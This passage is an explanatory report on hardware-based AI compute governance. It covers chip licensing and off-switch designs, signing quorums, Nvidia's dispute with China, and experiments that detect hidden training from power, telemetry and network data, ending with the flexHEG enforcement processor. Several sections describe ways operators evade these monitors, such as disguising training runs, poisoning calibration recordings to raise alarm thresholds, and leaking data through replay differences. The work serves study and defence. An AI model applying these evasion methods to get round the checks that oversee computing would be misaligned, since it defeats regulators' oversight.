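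Intel showed that a chipmaker can sell hardware with features that stay locked until the customer supplies a valid key. But a customer who never paid still had a working processor, so the scheme provides little evidence of how well a lock on the whole chip would resist a hostile owner. The scheme was also unpopular. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* reports complaints that customers were paying twice for circuits they already had. Intel left the scheme out of newer processors and archived its public code in November 2025.

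Nvidia's customers can already run a licence server for its software inside their own data centre, with no connection to the company. They download the licences and load them onto the server by hand, much as the owner of an isolated AI cluster would have to do with chip licences.

### A version for chips already sold

Petrie's 2024 design puts the licensing in firmware, so that an update could add it to existing chips. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the regulator's signature is genuine, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used. If all three checks pass, it records the number, adds the licence's cycles to its allowance and starts work. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

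These checks prevent an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, or on one chip repeatedly. The owner might instead reinstall genuine firmware that predates licensing. To prevent this, the chip records the oldest firmware version it may accept. Updates can raise this minimum, but nobody can lower it. This does not help if Nvidia releases a flawed version, because an owner who refuses later updates can exploit the flaw indefinitely. Nvidia's mining limiter had a similar problem when the company released a driver that disabled it.

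An owner who expects trouble could also save up licences. Petrie suggests that regulators demand an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

Petrie expected this to be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because the chip does not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. The estimates were three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and, at best, a year to deployment. The H100's public documentation suggests that the chip has the necessary security features, but does not specify how much protected memory is left to record used licences. The firmware approach is the easiest to attack physically. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on AI training, rates the approach's resistance to tampering as low.

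### Thousands of locks on one chip

A more secure design followed in September 2025. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip sends it to the licensor, probably through the owner.
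3. The licensor signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, increases its allowance.
5. Each operation the block performs uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops.

Each block performs a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or sending data left if an address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. A chip with stopped blocks would produce faulty results. Petrie uses permission that expires because a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown location.

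The random numbers prevent old licences from being reused, without requiring a record of them. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. That makes about 3.65 × 10^13 licences, but a 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. The chance that a new number matches one from an old licence is about 1 in 10^25.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the total is

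10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million, and 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would be barely enough once designers add protection against voltage attacks and information leaking through power consumption. Even blocks ten times larger would use only 5% of the chip's transistors, which is noticeable but not obviously prohibitive.

Attackers normally need to find only one weakness, but spreading the blocks out forces them to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. A sudden change in voltage might make one block skip its check, but Petrie would vary the timing of the checks so that a single disturbance could not affect them all. Editing the circuits with an ion beam would take thousands of precise cuts per chip, and most such tools are too coarse for the newest chips. The blocks also contain no secret worth stealing, since their public key can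 check signatures but not create them.

However, because the blocks are identical, a logical error in the design or a mathematical break of the signature method would defeat all 10,000 at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. That block would store 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an attacker who had kept them all might know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. With a one-second delay per guess, trying every combination would take 2^25 seconds, or about a year. This design is weak by the standards of cryptography, but it would survive a breakthrough that defeated the others.

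Other engineers have published circuits for the main components, including a compact signature checker and a random number generator of about 70 transistors. Petrie does not report building or simulating a complete block, or fitting thousands of them into an AI chip. Fitting them in may be harder than building one, because a block must not delay the signals that pass through it and a faulty one could stop a lawful owner's chip from working.

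Renewals would also be awkward for secret facilities. A chip with 10,000 blocks, each sending a 16-byte random number, would send out 160 kilobytes at every renewal. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a guard could not easily tell whether someone had replaced them with encrypted secrets.

### How long it would take

CNAS estimated that development would take leading firms 18 months to four years. If that estimate held and the chips then took four more years to spread, a project that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

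Older chips would quickly become a small share of total computing power if production kept growing. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip required a licence, the older chips would provide half the total after ten months and less than 4% after four years. But they would still work, and anyone who wanted to avoid the rules would have good reason to buy them.

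A firmware update could cover some of these chips in the meantime. If governments could not force owners to install it, Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. This would give cloud companies a reason to install the update, but would do little to persuade smugglers.

### Who signs

CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew the licences. A manufacturer already has the servers and the customer records. But Petrie argues that it should not decide which licences to renew, because refusing a customer would bring bad publicity. It could still distribute licences that a regulator had signed.

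A regulator has less of a commercial conflict of interest, but if it belonged to one government, that government could stop data centres in other countries by declining to renew their licences. For chips designed by American companies, that government would probably be the US. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. The IAEA, which advocates often cite as a model, works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

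The third option is a quorum, in which a licence is valid only if several parties sign it. Petrie gives the example of two-thirds of a group of approved regulators. A quorum makes theft harder and prevents one government from issuing licences alone. It does not necessarily prevent a minority from shutting chips down, because a chip that needs renewal stops when too few parties sign. If there are *n* signatories and a licence needs *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block it. With nine signatories, the choices look like this:

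| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

Under the two-thirds rule, four governments could stop the chips of the other five. A threshold of three would make a shutdown much harder, but any three members could then license whatever they liked. Ansari mentions proposals to require agreement among several jurisdictions before anyone disables chips, but says that nobody has designed such a system in detail. A detailed design would have to specify who the signatories are and what happens when one does not answer.

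### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

The political difficulty became clear in 2025, although Nvidia had not announced any licensing scheme. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over its H20, a less powerful AI chip made for the Chinese market. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited calls in the US Congress for chip tracking, and unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*), but this one threatened H20 sales, which the United States had allowed to resume only about two weeks earlier.

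Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back door. The following week it published a longer statement in English and Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the statement also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking and disabling chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off-switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company accepts features such as remote wiping on a phone, because they are optional and the user controls them.

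CNAS had argued a year and a half earlier that licensing requires neither secret monitoring nor back doors. That answers the charge of secrecy well, since buyers would know about the licence before they paid, but it does not answer the parking-brake objection, because they still could not release the brake. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure also applies to the licensor's signing key. Petrie's design removes the single point of failure from the chip, but its thousands of blocks would still accept any licence signed with the right key.

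Supporters of the Chip Security Act have distanced themselves from off-switches. The Center for AI Safety says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes establishes only that the bill does not require them. The center defends location checks partly by arguing that they cannot affect a chip's performance.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists offline licensing among the features that could help enforce export rules, and Petrie and CNAS both suggest easing controls on chips with such features. A buyer who would otherwise get no advanced chips might accept a licensed one. But Chinese regulators would be unlikely to welcome a chip with a real off-switch, since they demanded an explanation of the H20 on suspicion alone.

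### When a licence fails to arrive

Licensing would also create a new way for essential services to fail. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, or a power company that uses it to balance the grid, could lose it because of a cyberattack on the licensor, a broken network or a dispute between governments. Nvidia lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the machines that contain its processors. CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-centre chips, which would exempt the processor inside a scanner, but a hospital that sends its scans to a data centre would still be at risk.

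Petrie proposes dealing with a broken connection by making licences last for days and having a backup route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. However, the 2025 design resets every allowance to zero when the chip loses power, so a blackout could wipe out those spare days just when the grid operator most needed its computers. Under the firmware design, the chip would lose only the rest of its current licence and could store others for later.

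Longer licences would give hospitals more protection but would also weaken the regulator's control. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. During a one-month licence they could perform

10^4 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 10^25 operations,

which is the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A regulator that discovered the project on the second day could not use the licence to stop it for another four weeks.

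Losing a signing key could be even more disruptive, because the chips that depend on it would stop for good if every copy were destroyed. Petrie therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places. Each backup gives a thief another target, and a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. The matching public key is part of the chip's physical circuit, which prevents tampering but also prevents the licensor from replacing it after a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage, and requiring several parties to sign.

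### What the licensor can know

If the hardware works, a licence controls who can use a chip and for how much computing. A regulator could also make a verified location a condition of renewal. The meter does not record what the computing is for. Petrie would let the regulator ask applicants what they plan to do, but the regulator would then have to rely on their honesty or on its own investigators.

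If those investigators found that a company was using its chips to plan cyberattacks, the regulator could refuse to renew its licence, and the chips would stop within days, even in a country whose courts would not help. But a cloud company's chips may serve thousands of customers, and refusing its licence would cut off customers such as hospitals along with the attacker. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models or approved jobs. The blocks, or a separate rule-checking processor, would then have to identify what work the chip was doing, which a counter of clock cycles cannot do.

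## Experiments in checking what work a chip is doing

In 2026 several teams studied whether an outsider could tell what work a chip is doing, by measuring the electricity it uses or by recording the data that enters and leaves its data centre. Most had in mind an agreement that would let companies run AI models but limit the training of new ones. The operator would declare what its chips were doing, and a verifier would check that they were not also training a model in secret.

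In inference, data passes forward through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, and then an update that changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The extra steps affect the chip's power use, temperature and memory traffic.

The experiments sort work into technical categories such as training and inference, and do not try to separate good purposes from bad ones.

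### Recognising training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran the kind of test against disguised work that Ansari had found missing two months earlier. They took nine measurements that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and read them once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, and trained a classifier on those runs. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms at any moment across 100,000 chips.

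The researchers then ran five rounds in which they invented new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on the results. It learned to catch every disguise it had trained on, but a real evader would not supply examples in advance. In the last round, where the evader could study the classifier's previous version, the classifier caught only 43% to 87% of training under disguises it had not seen. When groups of up to eight GPUs worked together, it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training.

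Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defender has a lasting advantage, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference and no disguise can remove that difference. The ratio does hold for each token, but the monitor has no count of the tokens the chip has processed. A more immediate problem is that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. The method therefore needs chips that can authenticate their own readings.

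In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by measuring from outside the chip. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a wire, to the power cable of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 ordinary five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The most useful clue was the update at the end of each training step, when the chip waits on its memory and the current briefly dips.

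They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. When they trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the hardest. An extra rule that looks for the dip raised that to at least 98%. However, they added the rule to deal with this disguise, so its success is weak evidence of how well the method would handle a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. That would be a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors, but perhaps acceptable to a government that wants a single secret model and can wait.

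### Recognising departures from a declaration

Both classifiers learn from examples of forbidden work, so they may miss work disguised in a way nobody anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tests a monitor trained only on the declared work, which flags everything else. To evade it, an operator must make the chip's current resemble that of the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

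Kimpson clamped a coil to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. The chip ran a language model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows, calculated 25 features of each window, and fitted a model called an isolation forest to the declared work alone. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they get higher scores. Kimpson then took separate recordings of declared work and set the alarm threshold so that 5% of their windows would trigger it.

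The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise, although its reference recordings contained no training. Kimpson also tested it as a continuous alarm, which went off when three of five successive windows looked suspicious. The windows overlapped and began one second apart so that the alarm could react quickly. On the test day, the declared inference concealed 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. Kimpson excluded four that the recording cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The alarm was already on when 47 of these began. For the remaining 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

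The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That sounds better than it is, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and did declared inference for only 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes. The one alarm came during idle time. If false alarms occur at random *r* times an hour, the chance of seeing none in 0.475 hours is

e^(−0.475 × *r*),

which is still 5% when *r* is 6.3. The test therefore cannot rule out about six false alarms an hour on a single busy chip.

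The disguises also did not adapt to the monitor, and Kimpson's recordings did not include the disguise that had most reduced detection in the two earlier studies. The margin was thin too, since the hidden training that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. Slightly different calibration data could have raised that threshold to 0.641.

### When the reference recording is wrong

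The verifier needs a reference recording of the declared work running on the operator's own chip. One part of the recording trains the monitor on what is normal, and the other sets the threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when either part is wrong.

If the inspectors record text generation for both parts but forget to record the chip at rest, the monitor flags an idle chip as suspicious. In Kimpson's test, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, meaning that the monitor is useless but everyone can tell.

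If the inspectors use idle recordings to set the threshold but not to train the monitor on what is normal, the idle windows are unfamiliar and get high scores. The threshold rises from 0.629 to 0.786 to let them pass, and hidden training then passes too. This monitor missed all 188 episodes but raised no false alarms, so a verifier would have thought it was working perfectly, which Kimpson calls a silent failure.

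An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training during the reference recording. The threshold is the score that 5% of the calibration windows exceed, so once training makes up about 5% of those windows, the threshold rises to the scores that training produces. Adding 18 training windows (90 seconds of recording) to 340 windows without training hid the hardest run completely.

A verifier can look for silent failures by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings flagged 0.17%. But the monitor with the 18 added windows caught more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hidden run, so inspectors who used an easy test would have wrongly trusted it. Kimpson recommends testing with training that closely resembles the declared work, and preventing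 the operator from training during the reference recording. Inspectors should also record on several days, since a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Nuclear warhead inspectors face a similar difficulty when they compare warheads with a template, because someone must first show that the template is genuine.

### What an alarm means

Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm for undeclared work, unlike a classifier, which raises one for training. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI, which Kimpson counts as correct. It also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no new model.

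Kimpson tried both of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One flagged every window of prompt reading as training, while the other accepted nearly all the prompt reading but missed the hardest hidden run entirely. A verifier could not have known from the classifiers alone which result to expect.

Neither kind of alarm detects what a computation is used for. If a company's declared chatbot helps a customer plan a fraud, no alarm goes off, because the current matches the declaration. An alarm may go off, however, when a hospital runs a new tumour-detection program without declaring it. Kimpson suggests treating alarms as nuclear inspectors treat anomalies, as a reason to ask the operator for an explanation rather than as proof of a violation.

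### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson used a probe to monitor one chip, as did Gargiulo and Kulp, and Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight chips together. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. A meter on the cable that supplies a whole rack or building would be more practical than thousands of probes, but it would measure the mixed signals of many chips.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested such a meter on simulated data. Chips that train a large model together calculate for a moment and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm in their simulation. The rhythm of training drifts when chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a tone as its pitch changes.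 It divides a five-minute recording into short frames, picks one frequency in each, and looks for the sequence of frequencies with the highest score:

score = (total strength of the tone − total change in its frequency) ÷ number of frames.

A slowly drifting rhythm scores well. Random noise does not, because following its strongest frequency from frame to frame would require large jumps.

With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, at a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period. A day has 288 such periods, so a lawful operator would face about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence over a day cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%, and the method still detected 87% of runs under the best disguise the researchers found. In small-scale tests, an evader using this disguise also needed 93% more computation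 to train an equally good model.

All the power data came from a mathematical model of a data centre. The researchers based the training pattern on published measurements, but they had to design the inference pattern themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Some lawful work, such as running a model on a large batch of documents, may also have a regular rhythm and set off the alarm. Data centres may install equipment to smooth their demand on the electricity grid, in which case the meter would have to sit between that equipment and the chips.

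A power meter is worse at showing how much hidden computing took place. The same three researchers measured the energy per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, mainly depending on the data, and the cheapest hidden operation used 0.51. A verifier who cannot tell where in that range a declared job falls has to allow for the top of it. If the job was really at the bottom, the unexplained energy could pay for

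(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.1

hidden operations for each declared one. The chip would not have time for that many alongside the declared work. Even so, the calculated worst case was hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could do in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.) In an actual test, the researchers hid 0.41 times that capacity.

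The worst case falls to 0.059 if the verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed. No deployable method yet exists for finding the clock speed, and without it, re-running the work hardly helps. The calculation also covers only one chip, and extending it to a whole data centre is an open problem.

### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connections to the outside world, because a secret training run is of little use if its results never leave the building. Taps on every cable would hash all the data entering or leaving. The operator would keep the original data, and the verifier would receive only the hashes, which would reveal nothing about customers' messages or the company's models.

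Later, the verifier would pick some of the hashes at random. The operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would confirm that the data produces the same hash and then re-run the computation. If the operator claims that a piece of data was a chatbot's answer to a particular question, re-running the declared model on that question should produce the same answer.

A random sample can be small. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

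1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 0.1% of the records are false (*p* = 0.001) and the verifier checks 3,200 of them (*k* = 3,200), the chance that every check misses is 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.04, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching the operator. This works as well for a billion records as for a million. But 0.1% of a billion is a million false records. If the operator needed only a thousand, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one. The formula also assumes that the secure facility recognises every false record it checks.

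The taps would not need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics, would let the operator see everything the verifier receives. Where the equipment needs random numbers, each side would commit to a number before either side revealed its own, and the device would combine the two so that neither side could control the result.

Nobody has built this device yet, although other engineers have built equipment that filters traffic at 100 gigabits a second, the speed of a typical link at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

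The design also relies on two things that it doesn't provide. Inspectors would have to make sure that the building has no secret cables or transmitters, and the secure facility would need a reliable way to replay the work. If a replay can differ slightly from the original answer, an operator could hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that current replay methods leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

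200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. That is a worst case, in which the operator manipulates every answer at full capacity, but it is too large a leak to ignore.

### Replaying inference and training

Replays differ because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order may depend on how many requests a GPU is handling at once. Occasionally the change is enough to make the model choose a different word.

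*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests that tolerate such differences. The first synchronises the random choices a model makes when generating text, then examines the output. It reliably detects a wrongly configured model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the provider can keep using standard software. At that size, it checks a batch of answers together, so it cannot identify which answer was wrong. The second test examines the model's internal calculations and can detect small deviations, such as a slight loss of numerical precision, from as little as one token.

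Providers could also make the calculations exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large model, apparently with little loss of speed. A verifier could then treat any difference as suspicious, if the operator recorded details such as the software version and how it grouped the requests.

Verifiers can replay training too. In some proof-of-training protocols, the developer saves copies of the model during training, and the verifier re-runs the training between two copies to check whether the first leads to the second. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a related system for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The system commits to intermediate results as it runs, and trusted hardware later re-runs a random sample. It slowed training by 11% to 36% and,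 for a 14-billion-parameter model, stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

Such protocols depend on the operator's cooperation. They can confirm that a declared training run happened as described, but they provide no evidence about undeclared runs. A treaty would therefore need to combine them with power meters or network taps.

### What a cryptographic proof costs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the model or the data, and the verifier does not have to trust any chip. The operator turns the computation into equations, commits to all the values in them, and answers random challenges that a false claim would almost certainly fail. One common technique checks a sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Checking a proof takes between a few milliseconds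 and about a minute, but creating one takes much longer. Xia and colleagues measured some of the times below and collected the others from the systems' developers.

| Computation | Model | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Generating one token | GPT-2 | 0.3 seconds |
| Processing 2,048 tokens once | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 7 billion parameters | About 4 minutes |
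| One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | About 5.5 minutes |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the systems use different hardware and security settings. In Xia and colleagues' own tests, proving one layer of a model during inference took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. Proving a fine-tuning step took about 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running it, although that system's developers put the ratio at about 1,000. At 253 seconds a step for the smaller model, one GPU would take 29 days to prove 10,000 steps, even though this form of fine-tuning changes only a small addition to the model. Proving the full training of a leading model this way is not feasible for now.

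Proving what a chip has computed is computationally demanding, partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while many proofs use whole numbers about 256 bits long. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model required 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fitted on one chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

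Proofs of inference may become practical much sooner. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second from a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100, which is faster than people read. Its system works directly with 8-bit whole numbers, which suit both AI chips and proofs. For training, Xia and colleagues suggest committing to every step and proving only a random sample. The sampling formula would apply again, but researchers still have to work out how little computation the commitments can require and how much data the operator would need to store.

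A provider can also choose weights that make a large model calculate no more than a much smaller one would. The proof will still pass, because it shows only that the declared calculation took place.

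## The flexHEG proposal for a second processor that enforces rules

The monitors in the previous section measure a chip from outside, so they give only indirect evidence of what it is doing. A design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put a second, smaller processor beside the AI chip. This processor could read the chip's instructions and data, check them against a rule, and block work that breaks the rule. FlexHEG is the most complete published plan for combining constraints, audit and enforcement in one device.

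David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, developed the original concept. A memo from August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by expert physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a provisional design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Petrie also wrote the licensing designs described earlier, and Aarne co-wrote the report on checking chip locations. ARIA then commissioned a three-part report, published in April 2025. The interim report lists two of its four authors, Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, under ARIA, so most of the feasibility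 estimates below come from people who want the technology built.

Dalrymple originally imagined a chip that would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself, without reporting to anyone. Governments would not need to know who owned it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and they thought nobody could justify so much trust in a device before it had been widely used. They expect early versions to need occasional inspections and a register of chips, both of which Dalrymple had hoped to make unnecessary. They also made enforcement optional, so a flexHEG device could instead just prove facts about its work, and governments would handle any penalties.

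### A processor in a sealed case

The guarantee processor would be a small general-purpose computer with a public design, its own clock and its own secret key. It would encrypt data leaving the chip so that only approved recipients could read it. It could also sign a statement such as "training this model took fewer than 10^25 operations" without revealing how the developer trained the model.

The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor would share a sealed case with a mesh of fine wires in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and the case would then erase the secret keys. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone unplugged the machine.

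The case may also have to destroy the chip, depending on the attacker. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think tamper evidence is enough if the aim is to verify what a chip has done. But tamper evidence would not stop a government that openly abandons a treaty from continuing to use its chips. To prevent that, the case could discharge capacitors into the chip or ignite a layer of nanothermite, which burns at very high temperature. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

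Makers of small security modules have used such cases for decades. An AI chip is harder to enclose because Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the walls. Repairs are also a problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3 was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If nobody may open the case, a minor fault could make an expensive chip unusable. A bigger case could include spares, but an attacker who opened it would get more chips for the same effort.

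### Where to put the guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to add these functions:

| Option | Security | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's main processor, inside a TEE | Can prove which program ran, but cannot stop the owner from running another | Shortest |
| New firmware in existing components | Harder to replace than software, but open to voltage attacks and difficult for outsiders to audit | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
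| A replacement network card or plug-in module | Outsiders can audit it, but an attacker can separate it from the chip more easily | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| A processor built into the AI chip | Best access to data and hardest to remove | 3.7–7.9 years |

The last estimate is that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the process would end between 2030 and 2034. The 2025 report's target was deployment by 2027, because companies were about to build huge data centres that might stay in use for years.

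For that reason, Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. Companies can replace it without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon already fits its own cards to some Nvidia systems. A guarantee processor on the card would be an "interlock", meaning that data has to pass through it.

The network card also carries less traffic than the connections closer to the chip, so encrypting everything costs less. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 simple operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips and perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so encrypting that traffic would take computing power equal to

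900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

of the chip's own. The same calculation gives about 11% for traffic between the chip and its memory, but only 0.5% for traffic to the wider network. As a rough guess, they consider a total cost increase of 1–2% acceptable in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political support.

However, much of the data doesn't pass through the network card. In Nvidia's largest systems, 72 chips exchange data over their own fast links. The card could read the chips' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might fake those readings. Nvidia's confidential mode also blocked such access when they wrote. Putting the whole rack in one case would protect the links, but the guarantee processor would still need a reliable way to observe the work inside.

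### Checking the work

The simplest check is to keep records for an auditor, as in the proof-of-training protocols described earlier. The device hashes the chip's memory at random moments, and the developer later gives the auditor full copies of that memory. This exposes trade secrets and takes skilled engineers a lot of time. The developer could keep the records private unless something went wrong, as with an aircraft's flight recorder.

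Automated scanning is more private. Software in the device would classify each job from its code, power use and communication patterns. It would have the same weaknesses as the classifiers in the previous section, but investigators could later run a better classifier on the old logs, so an operator who feared discovery would have to be more careful.

Petrie and Aarne recommend focusing research on a third approach, in which the developer's software declares every step of its computation. These declarations form a compute graph, which records the operation and inputs that produced each block of data. The guarantee processor recalculates random parts of the results to check that the declarations are true. Ideally, this processor would be as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

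A developer cannot always declare the full plan in advance, because some models choose which of their parts to use after seeing the input. The device would therefore record steps as they happen, but the records grow quickly. If each chip produced ten descriptions a second, at 1 kilobyte each, 100,000 chips would produce

100,000 × 10 × 1 kilobyte = 1 gigabyte a second.

One device could not keep a complete copy for long, so the guarantee processors would have to divide the analysis and combine their results.

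A more restrictive approach would let developers use the chip only through approved software. The software might have no command for a forbidden operation, or might require developers to declare a model's size before training it. This would avoid many false positives, but developers would have to change how they work. Adapting a popular framework such as PyTorch would save effort, but its designers did not intend it to withstand hostile users.

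### Counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. A large training run spreads those operations over thousands of chips. Each chip could attach a running total to the data it sends, and the receiving chip could add that total to its own. But when data comes back to a chip that has already worked on it, this method counts the same work twice.

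Their solution is to keep a separate count for every chip. Each interlock sends its whole list of counts along with the data. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own list, and where both lists include the same chip, it keeps the higher number. With two chips and very small numbers, the process looks like this:

| Event | List at chip A | List at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 20 operations | A: 20 | B: 0 |
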